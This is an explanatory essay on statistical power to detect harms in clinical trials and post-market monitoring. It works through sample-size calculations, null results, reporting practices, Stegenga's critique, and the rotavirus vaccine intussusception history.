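# Statistical power to detect harms and benefits in trials and post-market monitoring, from medicines to AI systems

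## What statistical power is, and why harms get less of it

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Medical researchers use it chiefly to decide how many people to enrol in a trial. In a randomised trial, they assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison, often an inactive placebo, and compare the two groups, or arms. They usually enrol enough people to detect the intended benefit. But the treatment may also cause harm, meaning any unwanted effect, foreseen or not, and a trial large enough to detect the benefit can be far too small to detect the harm. Makers of vaccines, driverless cars and chatbots face the same problem, as does anyone else who tests a product on a limited number of cases before releasing it to many more.

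Doctors worried about small numbers before they had a formal concept of statistical power. In 1854 Thomas Graham Balfour compared 76 children who took belladonna to prevent scarlet fever with 75 who did not. Two children in each group caught the disease, and Balfour declined to draw a conclusion. In a 2012 history for the James Lind Library, Michael Campbell describes this comparison and traces the formal concept of power to a 1928 paper by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The concept was still new to many medical researchers in the 1970s.

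### The terms

Suppose 40% of people recover from an illness untreated, and the developers of a drug hope it will raise that to 50%. Researchers analysing a trial of the drug start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the drug makes no difference. Even if that is true, chance will make the trial's two arms differ a little. So the researchers calculate a P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the null hypothesis and all their other assumptions are correct. Before the analysis, they choose a significance level, usually 5%. If P is at or below that level, they call the difference statistically significant and reject the null hypothesis. A two-sided test counts differences in either direction, for better or worse.

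If the drug does nothing, about 5% of such trials will still give a significant result, called a false positive. If the drug works, some trials will fail to reach significance, and these are false negatives. Power is one minus the false-negative rate. Researchers conventionally aim for power of at least 80%, and often 90% in trials against placebo.

A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If each arm has 385 people and recovery rates differ by 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 17 points. The 95% means that, over many trials with sound assumptions, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

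People with statistical training get these definitions wrong too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies covering more than 15,000 students, researchers, clinicians and others, and found misreadings in every group. The misreading that matters most for safety is treating a null result, one that isn't statistically significant, as proof of no effect. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

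### One trial, two questions

How many people does the drug trial need? Call the two recovery rates p₁ and p₂, and the number of people in each arm n. The observed difference varies by chance from trial to trial, and its typical variation, the standard error, is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n. To reach significance at the two-sided 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To clear that bar in 80% of trials, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting the true difference equal to the sum and solving for n gives the formula that Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets out for comparing two proportions:

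n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term is about 7.85. For recovery, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and the squared difference is 0.01. The result is about 385 people per arm.

Now suppose the drug also doubles the risk of a serious harm, from a background rate (the rate without the drug) of 1 per 1,000 to 2 per 1,000. The excess risk is therefore 1 per 1,000. The bracket in the formula shrinks to about 0.003, but the squared difference shrinks to 0.000001, so the trial needs about 23,500 people per arm, 61 times as many as the trial for benefit.

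Campbell notes that for yes-or-no outcomes the number of events matters more than the number of patients. With 23,500 people per arm, researchers would expect about 24 harms among the untreated and 47 among the treated, or roughly 70 in total. Under the formula, detecting a doubling of any rare harm takes about that many events, so the rarer the harm, the more people the trial needs. Detecting a common side effect that rises from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 people per arm, so the trial for benefit would usually detect it.

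In that 385-person trial, researchers should expect 0.77 cases of the rare harm in the treated arm and 0.39 in the other. The formula above uses an approximation that fails at such low counts, so Gan recommends exact tests, which calculate the probability of each possible split directly. If the drug is harmless, each case is about equally likely to occur in either arm. Five cases against none then has a two-sided P value of about 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, which misses the cut-off, while six against none gives 3%. A significant result therefore takes about six cases in an arm where fewer than one is expected, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 10,000.

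The same trial thus has 80% power to detect its benefit and about 0.01% power to detect this harm. In *Hollow Hunt for Harms*, the philosopher Jacob Stegenga (2016) calls these powerB and powerH, and argues that trial designers routinely raise powerB in ways that lower powerH.

### When nobody comes to harm

The likeliest count of harms in the treated arm is zero, with a probability of 46%. It is tempting to read that as a clean record. Suppose each person independently runs a risk p. The probability that all n people escape is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest risk that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing nothing solves the equation

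(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore says that if no events occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. For 385 people, the bound is 7.8 per 1,000, almost four times the drug's true rate of harm in the example. Lowering the bound to 2 per 1,000 would take 1,500 treated people with no cases.

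Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. They wrote for fellow surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no complications, and they applied the rule to well-known series of appendix and gallbladder removals. None of the series included a blood-vessel injury that led to the loss of a limb or life, but the upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations. Eypasch and colleagues thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation as the method of choice based on a single series.

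The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any event. The methods paper *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who find zero events reported to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

### What lowers power for harm further

The worked example is optimistic because it assumes that the harm appears during the trial and in the sort of people who took part, that it is recorded under a single name, and that the researchers were looking for it. Several of these assumptions are often false in real trials.

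The first reason harms get less power is short follow-up. Sponsors pay for a trial that lasts long enough to show the benefit, and some harms take longer to appear. Stegenga cites methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, which stunted children's growth by up to 2 cm and 2.7 kg, an effect that researchers found only three years after treatment began. Some antidepressant trials lasted only weeks. If the doubled risk in the example began in the second year of use, a six-month trial would miss it even with 23,500 people per arm. Singh and Loke (2012), in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, blame part of the problem on surrogate endpoints, laboratory measures that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A small, short trial can show that a diabetes drug lowers a marker of blood sugar, so the developer doesn't need to run one long enough to count complications.

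Investigators may also exclude harms from the analysis because they seem to have appeared too soon for the drug to be the cause. In a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone, with about 2,600 patients in each arm, investigators recorded 14 bladder tumours on the drug and 6 on placebo. They judged that 11 of these, all from the first year, were too early to be caused by the drug. Without them, the count is 6 against 3, too few to show that the drug raised the risk. Singh and Loke consider a year long enough for a drug to accelerate a cancer. They count the early tumours, drop one benign placebo case, and report a risk 2.83 times as high on the drug, with a confidence interval from 1.02 to 7.85, which barely excludes no effect. With so few events, a handful of decisions about which ones to count can determine the result.

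Investigators also exclude the people a treatment is most likely to harm. ASSENT-2, a large trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, excluded patients with any other disorder that an investigator thought would put them at increased risk. Such exclusions are meant to protect patients, and they also increase power to detect benefits because similar patients give less variable data. But if a treatment's excess risk falls entirely on people with kidney disease and the trial admits none of them, no sample size will reveal it. Singh and Loke give the example of varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, whose developers largely excluded people with heart disease or psychiatric illness even though both are common among smokers. A later pooled analysis of 14 trials found a significant increase in serious cardiac events, though other researchers, regulators and manufacturers have disputed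 findings of this kind. Some trials go further and give everyone the drug for an initial period, then drop those who do badly on it.

Trials also lose power to detect a harm when reports of it are split across different names. One participant may complain of drowsiness and another of lethargy, while a doctor writes "sedation". Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021), in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*, explain that the standard medical dictionary for coding such reports treats all of these as one condition, somnolence, and that grouping related harms raises power. In a hypothetical trial where 24 of 385 people on a drug become drowsy, against 10 of 385 on placebo, an exact test gives a P value of about 0.02. If the same cases are spread over four labels, with six on the drug and two or three on placebo under each, no label comes near statistical significance.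 Grouping too broadly also reduces power, because adding hundreds of unrelated complaints hides the excess of drowsiness.

Ascertainment, the process by which a study notices and records events, is harder for harms that nobody foresaw. Researchers measure the intended benefit in every participant, on a schedule, with the same instrument. They often learn of harms only when participants volunteer them, as Qureshi and colleagues point out, and nobody can list every possible harm in advance. Even an instrument that covers a harm may miss changes in its severity. The rating scale used in most antidepressant trials has one item on suicide, and it gives the same 3 points to any suicidal ideas or gestures. Stegenga observes that a patient could go from passing thoughts of suicide to severe and frequent ones with no change in score. Some early analyses of such data suggested that the drugs did not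 cause suicidal thinking.

Incomplete recording increases the sample size a trial needs. If investigators catch only half the cases in each arm, rates of 1 and 2 per 1,000 look like 0.5 and 1, and the trial needs about 47,000 people per arm instead of 23,500. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) write in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* that random errors of diagnosis also tend to hide real differences, and that these errors are more likely for harms because researchers define harms less precisely at the outset. In trials of inhaled steroids for chronic lung disease, for instance, pneumonia was reported more often in treated patients, but investigators had not planned to study it and had no X-rays to confirm it, so some of those cases may have been flare-ups of the lung disease.

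Testing many outcomes, or the same outcome many times, produces more false alarms, a problem called multiplicity. If researchers test 20 unrelated harms of a harmless drug at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here makes it 0.25%. This limits false alarms but cuts the power of the 23,500-per-arm trial from 80% to about 41%, and restoring it takes about 44,700 people per arm. In the 385-person trial, a significant result would require ten cases against none, rather than six. The test for benefit seldom loses power this way, because developers usually name one main outcome before they start.

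### What a null result is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on how far a null result should reassure anyone. Suppose there is a 30% probability, before the trial, that a drug causes a harm of a given size. If it does, the probability of a null result is one minus the power. If it does not, and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the probability of a null result is 95%. So after a null result:

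probability of harm = 0.30 × (1 − power) / [0.30 × (1 − power) + 0.70 × 0.95]

With 20% power this is 0.24 / 0.905, or about 27%. With 90% power it is 0.03 / 0.695, or about 4%. Doctors learn almost nothing from the first trial and a great deal from the second, yet both would appear in a journal as "no significant difference". They would learn even less from the 385-person trial. Its exact test almost never gives a significant result for the rare harm, whether or not the harm is real, so a null result leaves the probability at 30%.

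The 30% figure is itself a judgement. Stegenga suspects that such judgements tend to be too low, because companies rarely publish the first human studies of drugs they later abandon as harmful.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a null result can favour a real effect over no effect even when power is 90%. The calculation above misses this because it uses only whether the result was significant, not how close it came. An observed excess risk of 1.8 standard errors, for example, gives a P value of 0.07. The harm that a trial had 90% power to detect would be 3.24 standard errors. The observed excess is closer to that than to zero, so if those are the only two possibilities, Bayes' rule applied to the estimate raises the probability of harm from 30% to about 43%. The 4% is an average over all the null results such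 a trial might produce. It is useful for judging a design in advance, or a bare report of "not significant", but anyone who has the estimate and its confidence interval should use those. Recalculating power from the observed effect cannot replace them because it only restates the P value, as Gan explains.

### Where the burden of proof falls

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption of no difference and rejects it only if the data provide enough evidence against it. This assumption counts against a product when the question is benefit, but in its favour when the question is harm. A small trial with careless measurement will probably fail to show that a drug works, which leaves the developer with nothing to take to a regulator, but it will probably also fail to show that the drug hurts anyone. Altman and Bland think it is usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment without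 positive evidence for it, but they are much less comfortable with absence of evidence as a reason for inaction when the public may be at risk.

The conventional error rates also make harms easier to miss. Greenland and colleagues observe that a false-alarm rate of 5% alongside a false-negative rate of 20% favours the null hypothesis, and Gan interprets the gap as greater concern about false positives. Gan adds that researchers often adopt a stricter level, such as 1%, in trials of both efficacy and safety. A stricter level keeps useless drugs away from patients in efficacy trials, but it leaves more real harms undetected in safety trials. Its use for safety has to be justified by the damage false alarms do, such as frightening people away from a good treatment. It is hard to believe that this damage is always four times as important as the damage from a missed harm. Reversing the two rates,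 so that 20% of tests on a harmless drug raise an alarm and only 5% of tests miss a doubling of the rare harm, would take about 25,700 people per arm instead of 23,500.

Regulators can also reverse the presumption of safety by setting a safety margin, an increase in risk that a study must rule out before a product counts as acceptably safe. Imprecise results then count against the product. Even with no harms among its 385 treated patients, the trial in the example could not rule out a rate of 7 harms per 1,000 patients.

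## How much power published drug trials have had to detect harm

Real trials, like the invented one with 385 people per arm, have had little power to detect serious harms. Tsang, Colley and Lynd (2009), in *Inadequate statistical power to detect clinically significant differences in adverse event rates*, took published trials that had found no significant difference in serious harms and calculated their power, which the original reports had left out. Stegenga reports that it ranged from 0.07 to 0.37. If the treatments did cause those harms, the trials had a 63% to 93% chance of missing them. If doctors had thought a harm 30% likely, a null result from even the most powerful of these trials would lower that probability only to 22%. To reach 80% power for the same differences, a trial with power of 0.37 would need about three times as many patients, and one with power of 0.07 would need more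 than 30 times as many.

Trials can lack the power to detect common harms too. A 2013 study assessed how much doctors could have learned about the harms of five widely prescribed medicines by the time each came to market. It covered 12 trials of risperidone, sertraline, donepezil, strontium ranelate and extended-release tramadol. For each of 150 recorded harms, the researchers checked whether the trial had at least 80% power to detect the observed difference between drug and placebo. Power was below 80% for 122 of the harms (81%). It reached 80% for 10 of the 19 harms that affected at least 10% of patients, 18 of the 106 that affected between 1% and 10%, and none of the other 25.

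The 81% is easy to misread because the researchers calculated power from the differences the trials happened to find, and power calculated that way only restates the P value. In effect, they counted how many differences had P values above about 0.005. Some of those differences were probably due to chance, with no real harm for the trial to detect. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, see no value in such calculations. Power is more informative when researchers calculate it for a difference they chose beforehand because it would matter to patients.

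### Trials in four leading journals

*Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 184 drug trials published in the *BMJ*, *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between September 2015 and September 2016. All had a measure of benefit as their main outcome. Median follow-up was a year, and the median trial enrolled 556 people. A trial of that size with two equal arms has about 92% power to detect a harm that rises from 10% of patients to 20%, about 61% for a rise from 5% to 10%, and at most 16% for a rise from 1% to 2%.

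Investigators in 47% of the trials nevertheless reported P values for harms recorded as yes or no. One team compared clopidogrel plus aspirin with aspirin alone in patients who had just had a hole in the heart closed. At least one adverse event occurred in 14 patients on clopidogrel (16.7%) and 19 on placebo (21.8%), and the investigators concluded there was no significant increase. Phillips and colleagues calculate that the trial, with 171 patients, had 13% power to detect a difference of that size. Their figure also relies on the observed difference, so the confidence interval is a better guide. It ran from 17 percentage points fewer patients with an adverse event on clopidogrel to almost 7 points more. Because the outcome counted any adverse event, minor complaints could also have hidden a serious harm to a few patients.

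Many investigators also discarded information that would have raised power. In 84% of the trials, they reported how many patients had a harm at least once and ignored repeats, so a patient with one headache counted the same as a patient with twenty. Suppose a drug raises the average number of headaches from two per person to three, and everyone in an arm is equally prone to them. Researchers who count headaches need about 39 people per arm for 80% power. If they instead count people who had at least one headache, they are comparing 86% with 95% and need about 176 per arm. Real patients differ in how prone they are to headaches, which would narrow the gap between these sample sizes.

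The same review suggests that investigators plan less for harms than for benefits. Of the 184 trials, 40 had rules for stopping early based on evidence about benefit, and five had rules for stopping because of harm. In 38% of the reports, investigators did not explain how they had collected information about harms. In 89%, they listed only some of the harms they had recorded, chosen by inconsistent criteria such as a minimum frequency. Phillips and colleagues expect that trials in less prominent journals would look worse.

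Journal articles also leave out data that investigators have collected. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compared 202 trials' entries in the American public registry with the matching articles. The registry entries gave all serious adverse events for each arm in 99% of trials, and the articles did so in 63%. Anyone who combines trials using only the articles therefore loses some of the trials' power to detect harm.

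### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals try to improve trial reports through CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), a checklist of what every report should include. The CONSORT group added a supplement on harms in 2004, but none of the 184 reports in the Phillips review mentioned it. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) replaced the supplement, changing 13 items of the main checklist and adding three. Under the new version, researchers should state their objectives for harms as well as benefits, define in advance the harms they will measure, and describe how they identified any others. Junqueira and colleagues also advise against calling a treatment "safe", since readers may take the word to mean that it causes no harm.

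The 2025 edition of the main checklist includes much of this. It has a new item on how researchers defined and assessed harms, and researchers are also expected to report all harms in each arm. It is too early to know how much practice will change. *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* scored eight trials against the 2022 checklist and found median adherence of 50%, but most of those trials were older than the checklist.

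Better reporting does not itself give a trial more power, and the guidelines include little about power to detect harm. The 2022 update left the item on sample size unchanged. The 2025 checklist includes an item on how researchers determined the sample size. They generally base it on one primary outcome, as Hopewell and colleagues note, so a report can meet the standard without stating which harms the trial was large enough to detect. Researchers could easily add this for any harm they suspect in advance. With 1,000 people per arm, for instance, they could write that the trial had 80% power to detect a rise in liver injury from 1% to 2.7%. They cannot do this for unforeseen harms, because a power calculation needs a named effect. For those, a confidence interval calculated after the trial can show the range of differences compatible with the data, but 77% of the reports in the Phillips review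 gave no interval for the difference in any harm.

### Stegenga's argument

Stegenga thinks low power for harm is a predictable result of how developers design trials. Power depends on the size of the effect, the number of people and the variability of the data. He argues that developers have a strong financial reason to avoid concluding that a useful drug is useless, so designers use all three to raise the power to detect benefit. They may enrol the patients likely to benefit most, as some investigators did when they tested antidepressants on the most severely depressed. To reduce variability, they exclude people who are old, take other drugs or have other diseases.

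Some trial designers also exclude people after a preliminary run, which they call enrichment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysed 15 trials of antidepressants in children, and only three had positive results. Two of those three tested fluoxetine (Prozac), and their investigators had first given every child a placebo for a week and excluded those who improved markedly.

Stegenga also argues that the people trial designers leave out are often those a drug is most likely to hurt. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can damage muscle, and the risk is higher in women, older people and people with kidney disease. Stegenga observes that trials tend to exclude such patients. Regulators then approve drugs on evidence that contains little about harm, millions of people take them, and doctors report only a small share of the harms that follow. Because the errors at each stage make drugs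 look safer than they are, Stegenga concludes that medicine systematically underestimates harms.

### Which choices trade one power for the other

Stegenga writes that power for benefit and power for harm "trade-off against each other", but this is true of only some of the choices he describes. Suppose that in the trial with 385 people per arm, a fifth of eligible patients have weak kidneys. The drug doesn't help them, and it raises their risk of a serious harm from 1% to 11%. Everyone else recovers at the usual rates of 40% without the drug and 50% with it, and runs no extra risk. If the researchers admit everyone, the trial has 61% power to detect the benefit and about 50% power to detect the harm. If they exclude patients with weak kidneys, power for benefit rises to 80%, but the trial can no longer detect the harm because the drug doesn't raise the risk for anyone in it. Admitting everyone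 and doubling the size of the trial raises both, to 89% for benefit and about 80% for harm.

Excluding vulnerable patients makes a drug's benefits easier to detect but its harms harder to detect, as does dropping people who fare badly on the drug during a trial run. Enrolling more people increases the power to detect both, but it costs more. Measuring every outcome more carefully also helps with both. Dropping children who improve on placebo makes a benefit easier to detect, but it makes a harm harder to detect only if those children are also unusually prone to it. Enrolling people at high risk can increase both kinds of power. In a trial of a heart drug, for example, enrolling patients who are likely to have heart attacks yields more events, which makes it easier to detect whether the drug prevents heart attacks or causes them. Making a trial longer involves a trade-off only when the budget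 is fixed, because the money spent following 1,000 people for three years could instead be used to enrol more people for one year.

A regulator who wants to know whether a drug harms people with weak kidneys has to insist that some of them take part in trials, or that somebody studies them later. As Stegenga acknowledges, there is a good ethical reason to keep these patients out of early trials. There is no comparable reason, apart from cost, to keep a trial small or to count harms carelessly.

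### Does low power mean that harms are underestimated?

Stegenga's argument is weakest where it moves from low power to systematic underestimation. A small trial estimates excess risk imprecisely, but chance is about as likely to raise the estimate as to lower it. The underestimation arises when readers take "no significant difference" to mean zero excess risk. Researchers can recover much of the lost power by pooling the estimates instead. Three trials with 37% power each have about 80% when combined, provided they all measured the same harm in the same way and published the results for it.

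Pooling trials cannot correct for patients whom every trial excluded, events that nobody recorded, or missing reports. Junqueira and colleagues cite research finding that more than half the deaths and suicides during trials of psychiatric drugs were absent from the published articles. These failures can lower the estimate of harm itself, so they support Stegenga's conclusion better than low power does.

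Stegenga lists drugs that looked acceptable in trials but worse in use, including valdecoxib and fenfluramine, which manufacturers or regulators withdrew. The list is enough to show that trials miss serious harms, but not how often or how large the underestimate is overall, because it leaves out drugs whose suspected harms turned out to be false alarms.

Comparisons between kinds of study are more informative, though not conclusive. Singh and Loke cite an analysis of 58 meta-analyses that compared trials with observational studies, in which researchers follow people without assigning treatment. The two kinds of study gave estimates of harm with overlapping confidence intervals in 93% of cases, and there was no consistent difference between them. That counts against the idea that trials understate harms far more than other research does. But wide intervals overlap easily, and both kinds of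 study could miss the same harms. Stegenga cites another comparison, in which large trials whose investigators had looked thoroughly for harms gave higher estimates, on average, than non-randomised studies of the same treatments. This fits his view that randomised trials could be good at finding harms if researchers designed them to be.

### False alarms and exaggerated harms

Testing for every possible harm creates a multiplicity problem, since a trial may record more adverse events than it has patients. Only three of the trials in the Phillips review corrected for this. Phillips, Sauzet and Cornelius (2020), in *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, warn that hardly any real harm is likely to reach significance after a correction.

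Part of the answer is to use a looser cut-off for suspected harms than for unsuspected ones. Suppose a trial with 37% power to detect a certain harm finds more of it on the drug, with a p-value of exactly 0.05. If doctors already thought there was a 30% chance that the drug caused the harm, because similar drugs do, Bayes' rule raises that probability to about 73%. If the harm was one of hundreds of complaints that nobody had connected with the drug, and had a prior probability of 1%, the same result raises it only to about 6%.

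The 2020 review found 73 statistical methods for analysing harms, 61 of which can handle harms that nobody named in advance. Some are graphs that show every recorded harm at once, with the differences that are largest and hardest to explain by chance at the edges. Others calculate the probability that a harm is more common on the drug. These can take account of results for related harms, so that a rise in several kinds of heart trouble counts for more than a rise in only one. The methods are meant to find signals, which are patterns that suggest a harm and call for further study. None of the 184 trials used such a method.

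Harms that reach significance in a small trial also tend to look larger than they are. In the trial with 37% power, the true excess risk is about 1.63 standard errors, but only an estimate above 1.96 counts as significant. Every significant estimate of harm is therefore at least 20% too high, and the average one is about 60% too high. With 7% power, every significant estimate is at least four times the true excess. Readers who notice only significant results will dismiss most real harms and exaggerate the few they accept. Regulators who act on the first alarming trial may withdraw a drug over a risk that a larger trial would have shown to be tolerable.

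### Which error is worse

Any cut-off trades missed harms against false alarms, so choosing one means deciding which matters more. Stegenga cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued in 2000 that non-scientific values can influence what scientists infer from evidence, and the choice of a cut-off is a clear example. A false alarm can deprive patients of a good drug and costs the manufacturer sales. A missed harm injures patients who go on taking the drug. Nobody can calculate from the trial data how many people deprived of a useful treatment are equivalent to one person injured by a bad one.

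Investigators can, however, calculate what a given cut-off implies about the relative damage of false alarms and missed harms. Waiting for significance before warning about the suspected harm above means waiting until it is 73% likely, which makes sense only if a false alarm does nearly three times as much damage as a missed harm. Someone who thought the two errors equally bad would warn at 50%, which in that trial corresponds to a P value of about 0.18. The right threshold depends on the drug. Doctors might accept a high risk of missing a harm in the only treatment for a fatal cancer, but they should want a much lower risk for a new headache pill that competes with ten others. Yet the 5% convention is the same for both, and the manufacturer, which usually designs the trial, has more to lose from a false alarm than its patients do.

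## Rotavirus vaccines and a bowel obstruction too rare for the first trials

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and it kills mostly where families cannot get prompt treatment for dehydration. In *Global Illness and Deaths Caused by Rotavirus Disease in Children*, Parashar, Hummelman and colleagues (2003) estimated that it killed about 440,000 children a year, 82% of them in the poorest countries. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine licensed in the United States, went on sale in 1998. Its manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew it the next year because it sometimes caused intussusception, an obstruction in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next. Researchers have since looked for the same harm in newer vaccines, first in a trial of nearly 70,000 infants and then in the records of more than a million doses.

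### Six cases in 27 trials

The US National Academies report that Wyeth's vaccine, RotaShield, was 80% to 100% effective against severe rotavirus illness in randomised trials. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (1999), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), reports that 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 controls had intussusception across the 27 trials before licensing, a difference that was not statistically significant.

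Six cases were too few for any excess among vaccinated infants to reach statistical significance. About 68% of the infants received the vaccine, so if it was harmless, each case had a 68% chance of occurring in a vaccinated infant. The probability that at least five of the six cases would occur in vaccinated infants is then 39%, and the probability that all six would is 10%. The smallest excess that would have reached significance is ten cases among vaccinated infants and none among the others.

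Experts later settled on an excess risk of about 1 in 10,000, so the trials should have produced roughly one extra case. If the background rate over the trials' follow-up was 2 per 10,000, close to the rate among the controls, the expected counts would be three cases in the vaccinated group and about one in the control group. An exact test would then have roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of detecting the excess (0.05% power). Reaching 80% power with two equal arms would take about 390,000 infants in each. Counting only cases in the week after each of the three doses would remove most of the background cases and cut this to about 125,000 per arm, but investigators would need to know in advance which week to look at.

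Officials took the six cases seriously. Three of the five vaccinated infants had fallen ill within about a week of a dose. The 2016 review *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* recounts that the package insert listed intussusception as a possible adverse event and that CDC's vaccine advisory committee asked for monitoring after release. The trials had too little statistical power to confirm the signal, but monitoring for more cases was under way when doctors began using the vaccine.

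### Fifteen reports and a suspension

By 7 July 1999, the national passive reporting system, which relies on doctors, manufacturers and families to report events, had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield. Eight of the infants needed surgery, one of them lost 18 cm of bowel, and all recovered. By then infants had received an estimated 1.5 million doses.

To judge whether 15 was a lot, CDC started from a background rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infant-years. The week after each of 1.5 million doses adds up to about 29,000 infant-years, so 14 to 16 infants should have had intussusception in those weeks by chance. Only 11 reports described cases within a week of doses given before June, so on a simple comparison RotaShield looked harmless or even protective.

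That comparison was misleading for two reasons. Doctors don't report every case, and *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002) describes a later study that found the system captured about 47% of them. At that rate, 11 reports would represent about 23 cases. The expected number was also too high because it was based on an average for the whole first year of life. Intussusception is much rarer at two or three months, when most infants have their first dose, than at six months. When the infants fell ill was more informative than the number of reports. Of the 15 infants, 12 fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 fell ill after their first dose.

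CDC also had two small studies. In a Californian health plan, infants had 5.7 times the usual rate of intussusception in the week after a dose, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. In Minnesota, five of 18 infants with intussusception had received the vaccine, all within the previous two weeks. CDC acknowledged that neither study had adequate power and that the evidence did not establish causation. It nevertheless recommended that doctors postpone vaccination until November, for reasons that a fixed 5% cut-off does not take into account. All three sources suggested a higher risk, more data would arrive within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months off in most of the country, so waiting would do little harm if the alarm was false.

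The additional data confirmed the harm. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, started with infants who already had intussusception, which is far more efficient than vaccinating hundreds of thousands and waiting for cases. They found that the rate of intussusception was 29 times as high from day 3 to day 14 after a first dose as at other times, with a confidence interval from 16 to 54. They estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. In October 1999, Wyeth withdrew RotaShield and the advisory committee withdrew its recommendation.

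Some researchers still doubted that RotaShield had increased the total number of intussusception cases. Hospital admissions for the condition had barely risen while the vaccine was in use, so perhaps it only brought forward cases that would have happened anyway. But Murphy's team estimated that vaccinating every American infant would raise the total by 28%. Because only 12.8% of infants had received the vaccine, the expected rise was less than 4%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. The expert panel at a workshop summarised by Peter and Myers considered the timing explanation intriguing but unproven. It estimated about 1 extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000.

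### A trial built around the harm

Merck was partway through developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. It used a cow virus instead of RotaShield's monkey virus, and there were some biological reasons to hope it would not cause intussusception. Merck tested this in the Rotavirus Efficacy and Safety Trial (REST), which began in 2001 and ran for four years at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. This was the trial's primary safety question, and it determined the trial's size. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), most of them Merck researchers, explain the design in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*.

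They treated the number of cases in each arm as a Poisson variable, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a steady rate. Call the rates λ_V for vaccine and λ_C for placebo, and their ratio, the relative risk, R. Once the total number of cases is known, the number in the vaccine arm follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The probability that any given case falls in the vaccine arm is

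π = λ_V / (λ_V + λ_C) = R / (R + 1)

π is one half if the vaccine is harmless and 10/11 if it multiplies the risk by ten. Researchers can therefore calculate the exact probability of any split of cases, without the approximations that fail when counts are low.

REST used this model in two ways. An independent board learned which arm each confirmed case belonged to as soon as it occurred, and could recommend stopping the trial if the vaccine arm had significantly more cases. For the 42 days after any dose, that meant six vaccine cases against no placebo cases, or eight against one. A second boundary, designed to detect RotaShield's pattern, compared vaccine cases in the first week after a dose with placebo cases over the full 42 days, to include more placebo cases. Given the unequal periods, only about 17% of the cases counted should be vaccine cases if the vaccine is harmless. Three vaccine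 cases in that first week would cross this boundary if the placebo arm had no more than one case in its 42 days.

The designers deliberately did not correct for the multiple testing that comes from checking after every case. They accepted more false alarms in return for a quicker response to a real harm.

To finish successfully, the trial also had to show that the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk was no higher than 10. Merck would enrol 60,000 infants, then add groups of 10,000, up to 100,000, until the results met this safety margin. The margin was lax in absolute terms, since ten times the assumed background rate would mean about 13 extra cases per 10,000 infants, far worse than RotaShield. But Heyse and colleagues point out that with so few cases, the trial could meet the margin only if the observed ratio was low. They expected about eight cases among 60,000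 infants. Four cases in each group would meet the margin, but five in the vaccine group and three in the placebo group would not.

The designers simulated 10,000 sequences of cases for each scenario. A vaccine with no excess risk had a 0.06 probability of stopping the trial by mistake. A vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had a 0.85 or 0.91 probability of stopping it, depending on which of two CDC analyses was used for the pattern. The last two probabilities are probably too high, because both analyses came from the CDC study that estimated the excess to be as high as 1 in 4,670. If the true excess was 1 in 10,000 and all of it fell in the week after a dose, a rough calculation from the same boundaries gives a probability only slightly above 0.5.

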